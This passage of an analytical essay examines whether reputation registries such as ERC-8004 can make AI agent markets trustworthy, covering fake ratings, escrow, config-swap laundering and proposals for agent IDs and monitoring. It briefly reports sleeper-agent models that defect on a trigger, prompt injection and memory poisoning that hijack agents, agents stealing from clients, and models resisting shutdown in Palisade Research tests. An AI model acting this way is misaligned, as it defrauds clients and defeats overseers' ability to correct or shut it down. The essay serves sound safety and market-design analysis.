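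One solution is a side payment, a reward for truthful reports that comes from outside the deal. Jurca and Faltings proposed the procedure described in the first section, in which clients and providers report on each other's honesty, as an alternative to such payments. Rewarding truthful reports is difficult because nobody can directly observe whether a report is true. A market can instead compare it with a report from another client who used the same agent.

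Suppose reliable and unreliable agents are equally common, and that reliable ones satisfy 90% of their clients and unreliable ones 40%. A satisfied client should then expect a 75% chance that another client was also satisfied, while a dissatisfied client should expect a 47% chance. If the market pays 1 whenever two reports match, a dissatisfied client expects 0.53 for telling the truth and 0.47 for lying, which is a weak incentive. If the market instead pays 1.5 when both reports are bad and still pays 1 when both are good, a dissatisfied client expects 0.79 for telling the truth and 0.47 for lying. A satisfied client expects 0.75 for telling the truth and 0.38 for lying. Both now have a clear reason to be honest, provided they expect the other client to be honest.

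But two clients who agreed to always report a good job would collect 1 every time, which is more than they would earn by reporting honestly. An operator who controlled both accounts could collect the rewards and also improve its score. The scheme also needs a second rater, and by ASPERN's count 92% of rated agents don't have one. The first draft of ERC-8004 by De Rossi and colleagues lists incentives for feedback only as a possible future addition.

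Escrow is a simpler way to collect reports, because the evaluator must judge the work before the agent can be paid. Recording that judgment takes no extra effort from the client. The judgment is trustworthy only if the evaluator has no stake in the result, so a client who gets a refund by rejecting the work shouldn't be the evaluator.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the registry. It should define what each tag measures and on what scale, and replace the plain average with a median or something similar, so that one extreme number can't outweigh all the others. It should limit how much each rater can influence a score and treat accounts with a common source of funds as one rater. It should also hide agents that aren't working and require, or at least display, evidence that the rater dealt with the agent. The researchers have not built or tested these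 changes together.

Requiring proof of payment would probably remove most of the current ratings. An operator could still hire its own agent and get the payment back, minus any fees. With a 5% platform fee, a false record backed by $100 of payments would cost $5, which is far more than a quarter of a cent but not enough to protect a client about to pay $70.

Payments are also hard to link to agents. For 668 of the 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, the money went to a single escrow contract used by Virtuals Protocol, a company that helped develop ERC-8183. The contract later paid the agents at addresses that matched none of the wallets listed in the registry, so outsiders could confirm that someone had paid, but not that the money had reached the agent being rated. Xiong and colleagues also suggest making raters put up a stake that they would lose if someone proved a rating false.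 This would discourage fake ratings, but honest clients would also have to risk money to file a report that earns them nothing.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes more detailed records for software work. An agent would have a separate "card" for each type of task, such as debugging or security auditing. Each result on the card would show how thoroughly it had been checked, from an automatic scan to tests to an expert looking for faults. More thoroughly checked and more recent results would count for more.

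Their example is a security audit of a contract that holds $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but its only security work is ten tasks checked by automatic scanners. A newer agent has done 30 security tasks, and expert reviewers judged 85% of them successful. A single overall score would favour the first agent. With separate cards, the client ignores the debugging record and chooses the second, or asks the first for a larger stake.

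The second agent is the better choice, but with only 30 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 94% by a standard calculation. Splitting records by task makes each one shorter, which is a serious drawback in a registry where most rated agents have a single rater. Chishti and colleagues present a concept rather than a working system, and their open problems include how to measure the strength of checks and how to treat newcomers.

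Keeping a separate card for each type of work suits ratings of ability better than records of honesty. Skill at debugging is weak evidence of skill at security auditing, but an agent that stole from a debugging client may well steal from a security client too. Suppose the agent in the running example earned half its income from each type of work, and a theft ruined only one card. It would keep half its business and so would steal, just as it did when half of all clients ignored records. An agent's proven thefts would therefore have to appear on all its cards, even if ordinary ratings stayed separate.

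Validation could supply better evidence than client ratings. In the discussion thread for the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, one developer describes a scheme in which others have 24 hours to challenge a computation's result, or up to 48 when the network is busy. The outcome is then recorded in both the validation and the reputation registry. The developer intends the scheme for expensive computations, and a day's delay would make little sense for a job that takes minutes. Validators who repeat the work would need stakes large enough to make false approvals unprofitable, and someone would have to check the validators too. Proof that a particular model ran doesn't show that its answer was good.

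None of this stops a thief from returning under a new name. Gatta and colleagues distinguish between a protocol identity, which lets people recognise the same registry entry, and an economic identity, which leads to someone who can be held responsible. ERC-8004 provides only the first. A market could add the second by accepting only agents whose operators have proved who they are. This would work much like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers.

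World Chain is a blockchain that verifies that its users are human. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, it adopted the ERC-8183 escrow standard in March 2026, and jobs there can require the client and the evaluator to be verified humans. If ratings could come only from verified clients, a dishonest agent would find it much harder to invent customers. It could still start again under a new identity, however, unless its operator had to be verified too.

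### The case for leaving so much out

De Rossi and colleagues left these features out deliberately. Their example tasks for agents range from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis, and no single scoring rule or level of checking would suit both. Storing only basic records also keeps costs down. Other companies can build scoring services, auditor networks and insurance on the same public data. They can use more sophisticated methods than a smart contract could run cheaply, and change them without asking everyone to adopt a new standard.

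This also avoids giving one company control over every agent's reputation. If a scoring service starts selling good scores, clients can switch to another that reads the same ratings, and no agent has to rebuild its record. The designers warn in their text that false identities can distort the raw average, and the current contract requires anyone who requests an average to specify whose ratings to include.

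The registry's openness has already let Xiong and colleagues detect coordinated ratings, because every rating and the funding of every account were public. Outsiders usually can't examine a private platform's ratings this way.

The argument is strongest for scoring, because a better formula can be applied to old ratings at any time. It is weaker for evidence, because no later service can reliably recover whether a rater had hired the agent if nobody recorded it. The designers also expected others to build systems for judging the raters, but Xiong and colleagues found that this layer did not yet exist. In the discussion thread for the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, a commenter objects that the proposal is really a directory of services and that its title, "Trustless Agents", promises too much.

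Anyone can also deploy the registry on another blockchain, and each copy keeps its own records. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link the copies, describes its developer's own agent, which runs on three blockchains and has a separate identity and an unconnected score on each. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on different blockchains. An agent's file can list its other registrations, but the owner writes that list and nobody checks it, so an owner whose agent has stolen on one blockchain can leave that registration out.

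## Whether a language-model agent can carry a reputation at all

A record attached to a name is useful only if the agent using that name tomorrow resembles the one that earned the record, and if somebody loses when the agent cheats. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents meet neither condition. They call reputation "structurally inapplicable" to these agents and think relying on it is harmful.

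The low cost of new names is only part of their argument. They accept that large enough deposits could make false identities unprofitable, but they think even an expensive name would not refer to anything stable enough to rate.

### Eight conditions and four features

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop in which an agent acts, others reward or punish it, their judgments accumulate in a record, and the record affects who gets the next job. They list eight conditions that this loop needs and four features of language-model agents that undermine those conditions.

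| Condition | What it requires | Features said to undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The entity that earned the ratings is still there later | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new identity is expensive | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
| Iteration | The same parties keep dealing with each other | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
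| Observability | Others can see or reliably learn what the agent did | Replaceable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | Both the agent and the community remember | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | The agent experiences a bad reputation as a cost | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Detachable memory, easy copying |

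An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or stored memory without changing the agent's name. The agent's persona, the character it presents, depends heavily on its instructions. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it works, so it can learn from a punishment only through text in its current context or in an outside database. The operator can erase that database, and attackers can write to it. One attack planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate just by sending the agent queries. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", which is text telling an agent that it has been punished. The agent may write contritely about what it did, but it loses the lesson when its context is cleared.

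Language-model agents are also easy to copy. An operator can run thousands of identical agents, and an outsider can build an approximate copy of a model by studying its answers.

Hu and colleagues derive four failures from these features. Clients can't tell what they are rating, old ratings don't predict new conduct, people then trust agents that may not deserve it because of their scores, and punishment can't reform the agents. Users may give larger jobs to highly rated agents for no good reason, while operators and regulators treat the score as a substitute for real safeguards.

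The paper's title comes from a comparison with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state or the whole person responsible. But those cases are mostly about guilt, which depends on who intended the act. A client deciding whether to pay in advance needs a forecast of the agent's conduct and someone who will lose by cheating, and can have both without a theory of guilt.

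### A new model behind an old name

Suppose an agent has done 500 jobs, 490 of them successfully, and earns its operator 6 units per job. The operator then switches to a model that saves 1 unit per job but succeeds only 80% of the time. The agent's name, payment address and 98% score stay the same. Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering". ERC-8004 allows the swap because its ratings stay with the registered identity when the software changes.

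A client who hires the agent the next morning is relying on another model's record. If the market shows a lifetime average, the score takes about a hundred more jobs to fall below 95%, and about twenty of those jobs fail instead of two. With a moving average that gives the newest rating a weight of 0.05, it takes about four jobs. (Both figures ignore chance.)

Suppose that clients pay in advance and all leave once the score falls below 95%. At d = 0.95, keeping the old, better model is worth 120 to the operator. Under the lifetime average, the swap brings in 7 per job for about a hundred jobs, which is worth 139, so the operator makes it. Under the moving average, the swap brings in 7 per job for only four jobs, which is worth 26, so the operator keeps the old model. The model learns nothing in either case, so whether the rating system deters the swap depends on its effect on the operator.

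This example illustrates Jurca and Faltings's distinction between two uses of reputation. A record of ability describes a particular configuration, so it goes out of date when the configuration changes, but a record used as a deterrent can still work after the change because it affects whoever chooses what runs under the name.

However, operators don't choose every change. Hu and colleagues point out that model providers often update their models without notice. An operator's ratings may then suffer because of a change it didn't know about, but the prospect of bad ratings gives it a reason to test the models it uses.

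Hu and colleagues warn of "fork laundering", in which someone clones a trusted agent and gains credibility because the clone behaves like the original. Ratings reduce this problem because the clone doesn't inherit them, so a client who checks them will see a newcomer.

Running many copies under one name is more dangerous. At d = 0.95, the agent in the running example has future fees worth 114 to lose. If it usually does one job at a time but accepts two at once, it can gain 128 by stealing from both clients. A thousand copies could rob a thousand clients before the first bad rating appears. The market would have to limit how much client money an agent can hold at once.

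### Whether a sanction has to hurt

Hu and colleagues describe sensitivity to sanctions in two ways. When they first describe reputation systems, they say that a bad reputation must bring penalties that "alter future behavior or constrain participation". In their list of eight conditions, the agent must also experience the damage to its reputation as a loss. They support this requirement with brain-imaging research in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain. Such research helps explain why people care about their reputations, but it doesn't show that an agent must be capable of pain to be deterred.

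The deterrence condition in the first section does not depend on whether the agent can suffer. An expected loss can affect an agent's conduct if the agent considers it when choosing what to do, or if the operator considers it when configuring the agent. Even if neither does, clients can stop hiring agents that cheat, which leaves mostly honest configurations in business.

CoopEval gives some evidence that models weigh future payoffs. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue more generally that any competent goal-directed system will respond to incentives. An agent planning an event already has to work around obstacles such as schedule conflicts. A fine or a ban is another obstacle to its goal, so the agent can respond to the penalty without feeling anything about it, as long as it knows the penalty exists.

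Hu and colleagues argue that fear expressed in one session doesn't carry over to the next. But deterrence depends on what an agent expects, and an agent can expect a punishment it has never received. The market could state the penalty at the start of every job, though this is less reliable than human memory because an operator who plans to cheat can remove the warning. Hu and colleagues also cite research in which models playing repeated games responded to the prompt without learning from experience.

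Selection by clients requires no foresight from the agent, but it works only after somebody has been cheated. It also fails against an agent that behaves well until it gets one very large job. Hu and colleagues cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that behave well under evaluation but stop doing so when a trigger appears. Safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A clean record would be weak evidence of what such an agent will do once triggered.

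The argument against relying on an agent's reputation is strongest for hijacked agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page. The attacker has no stake in the agent's reputation, and a trusted agent makes a better target. Fear of losing customers may lead the operator to improve security, but it doesn't deter the attacker.

Hu and colleagues also argue that punishing an agent serves none of the four traditional purposes of punishment. They say an agent can't suffer as it deserves, can't reform, and feels no lasting fear, and a deleted copy can restart in seconds. A market can work without making cheats suffer or reform. It can also exclude a cheat without deleting every copy, provided it can recognise the cheat's operator when the operator applies again.

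### Operators, firms and fixed configurations

Hu and colleagues accept that punishing the operator works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect such punishment to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, because the person who gets the blame may have had little control. They cite blockchain agents that already control their own wallets as an example of the extreme case, in which nobody is in charge.

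Long chains of delegation weaken the operator's incentive but don't remove it. An operator that loses customers whenever a subcontractor cheats has a reason to choose subcontractors carefully, even if it can't watch them. Agents without owners are a harder case. If such an agent must buy computing power to keep running, the threat of losing future income might deter it directly. An abandoned agent whose goals don't require money may have nothing to lose from a bad reputation.

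Hu and colleagues consider the objection that firms have reputations but no bodies, and reply that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on people. Shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But operators also lose wealth when their agents lose customers, so the reply distinguishes firms from ownerless agents but not from agents with an identifiable operator.

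A firm's reputation can also survive the replacement of all its staff. Arbel and colleagues note that a corporation remains the same legal entity after everyone in it has left. It can be liable even when nobody knows which employee was at fault. But firms rarely replace their whole staff overnight, while an operator can replace an agent's model in minutes. Clients therefore need to discount an agent's old ratings faster than a firm's.

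Hu and colleagues also answer two objections about future models. The first is that training may make personas more stable, and they reply that operators will still be able to swap and copy models. The second is that models that learn continually from experience may remember sanctions, and they reply that the behaviour of such models will also keep changing. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that past conduct will have no predictive value. Hu and colleagues also cite a proof that any behaviour with a nonzero probability in a model can be triggered by some prompt. This rules out a guarantee of good conduct, but a client also wants to know how often such prompts occur.

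They narrow their conclusion further when they discuss RepuNet, the experiment in which agents rated and dropped partners. They say reputation worked there because identities and configurations were stable and nobody attacked the system. If so, language-model agents can carry a reputation under controlled conditions, and the dispute is about whether an open market can provide those conditions.

Hu and colleagues propose an alternative that would provide some of those conditions. They would constrain agents in advance and monitor them while they work. Cryptographic proofs would tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Software would compare the agent's actions with a declared specification and restrict, isolate or stop the agent if it deviated. Any change in configuration would trigger a new evaluation and a "reputation reset". The reset implies that the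 market still keeps reputations, so the plan leaves room for rating fixed configurations.

Complete resets would create new problems. An agent with a working memory changes its configuration constantly. Hu and colleagues say that reflecting every such change in real time is "not realistically achievable", and they leave open how fine-grained the check should be. Suppose that only a new model triggers a reset, that the operator installs one every fifty jobs, and that newcomers must do seventeen unpaid jobs. An honest agent would then do about a third of its jobs unpaid.

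The last-round problem would also return before every update, because an operator could steal 70 and then start again alongside honest agents. A market could avoid this by resetting only the ability ratings and keeping the operator's record of thefts.

Constraints set in advance can't replace ratings of quality either. A rule can stop an agent from sending money to an unknown address, but it can't easily ensure a good translation. A client choosing among agents that all obey the rules would still want to know how well each has done past work.

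### Linking agents to people

Other researchers try to make it easier to identify agents and to hold someone responsible for them. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID can link to the company that runs the system, the instance's instructions and memory, past incidents, and any agent that created it. If an agent started several others to make scam calls, investigators could follow these links back to the original agent.

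Hu and colleagues object that such IDs label a container whose contents can change. The proposal partly answers this, because the part of the ID that names the system should change when someone replaces the model or trains it further. But this only works if the company running the system reports the change. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. People who run agents on their own computers would need another way to get an ID, and ID holders could lend their IDs to others.

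*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes linking agents to people or companies, much as number plates link cars to drivers. The public needn't see the owner's name, as long as an authorised body can find it when something goes wrong. The paper also proposes certificates for properties such as which tools an agent can use, which issuers could revoke if they became outdated. But some properties may be impossible to verify, and certificates can attract untrustworthy applicants. In one study the paper cites, websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

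*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes fingerprinting both the model and its behaviour, so clients could detect a swap the operator hadn't reported. This would help only if the fingerprints were accurate and hard to fake. Asking the agent who it is would not be enough, because, as *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains, an agent can keep describing itself the same way while whatever governs its behaviour drifts.

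Reputation can also be one safeguard among several. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) include it in a plan with four layers: market design, safety measures for individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. They expect no single measure to be sufficient, but hope that different measures will fail in different cases. Suppose reputation checks miss 30% of dangerous agents and monitoring misses 20%. Together they miss 6% if the failures are independent, but 20% if every dangerous agent that escapes monitoring also passes the reputation check. A hijacked agent with an excellent record passes the reputation check, so monitoring must be as strict for agents with good scores as for others.

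In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues discuss markets for AI agents that are partly separated from the human economy. They favour verifiable credentials as a basis for trust, and want safeguards in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. Like Hu and colleagues, they prefer constraints set in advance, but they do not conclude that reputation is useless.

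### Deciding which AI systems count as one agent

Arbel and colleagues agree that finding the operator isn't always enough. They call the link between an AI system's actions and a responsible person "thin" identity. An operator can't foresee every decision its agents make, just as a shop can't prevent every crime by an employee. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to sanction AI systems directly, which requires a "thick" identity that groups systems by the goals they pursue.

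They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied as long as either succeeds, punishing only one deters neither, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Copies of an AI agent raise the same problem. If they all pursue one goal, closing one copy's account may hardly matter to that copy, but taking money they all need could deter the whole group.

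Models may distinguish between losing one copy and losing them all. Palisade Research tested whether models would resist being shut down. Those that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the models may have responded only to the more dramatic wording.

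Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a digital certificate that identifies it. The AI systems in charge would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason not to share control with systems that might waste or steal those resources. Badly run A-corps would go out of business, and Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like coherent agents that respond to legal penalties.

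An A-corp could also carry a reputation, because its name, property and registered owner would stay the same when its models changed. But it is predicted to act coherently only in a long-run equilibrium, and it could still steal and move its money before victims sued. If the owner then formed another A-corp, clients could look up the owner and count the old company's conduct against the new one. Hu and colleagues welcome the proposal as a complement to their own, but say it rearranges liability without making the agent itself accountable.

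### What engineering can supply

Several of the eight conditions can be met outside the agent. A public database can serve as its memory, and a market can make new identities costly by requiring deposits or dues. Gatta and colleagues add that exclusion, legal liability and re-entry costs can create some economic persistence even when nobody knows the operator's real-world identity. An operator that stays in business can provide the repeated dealings and the sensitivity to sanctions. Other operators can learn from its punishment and instruct their agents accordingly.

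It is harder to ensure that an agent keeps behaving the same way. Proof that it is still running the same configuration rules out a secret swap, but the same model can behave differently when it reads different text. Repeated testing helps with ordinary variation but may miss a hidden trigger. Clients also can't observe everything an agent does, and may never learn that it leaked their data. If an agent has no owner and no need for money, engineers would have to give it something to lose, perhaps by requiring a deposit before it could act.

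### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would follow agents through a change of model. Researchers could measure how well earlier ratings predict success before and after the change, and whether an operator's record with one agent predicts how the operator's next agent behaves. If old ratings stopped predicting success but operators' records remained predictive, markets should rate operators for honesty and configurations for ability. If neither predicted anything, Hu and colleagues would be largely right. They cite tests in which agents scored 0.0 for identifiability, but a client can't tell from that score how likely an agent with a 98% record is to fail on its next job.

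Researchers could test whether sanctions must be felt or remembered to work by giving identical agents ordinary work instructions and clearing their memory after each job. They would tell half the agents at the start of every job that future clients will see their record. If that group cheated less, it would show that a stated consequence can be enough to deter cheating. In a second experiment, operators would choose the models and instructions themselves, with or without public ratings, to show how much of the effect comes from the operator.

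Tests of fixed configurations should include large jobs and attempted hijackings, since good conduct on small, safe jobs may not carry over.

It would also help to know who, if anyone, controls the agents that cause losses. A count would have to exclude placeholders like those Xiong and colleagues found on the ERC-8004 registry. If most losses came from agents with identifiable operators who could pay, making those operators cover the losses would address most of the problem, even if the agents themselves were unstable. The case for constraining agents in advance would be much stronger if most losses came from hijacked or ownerless agents.
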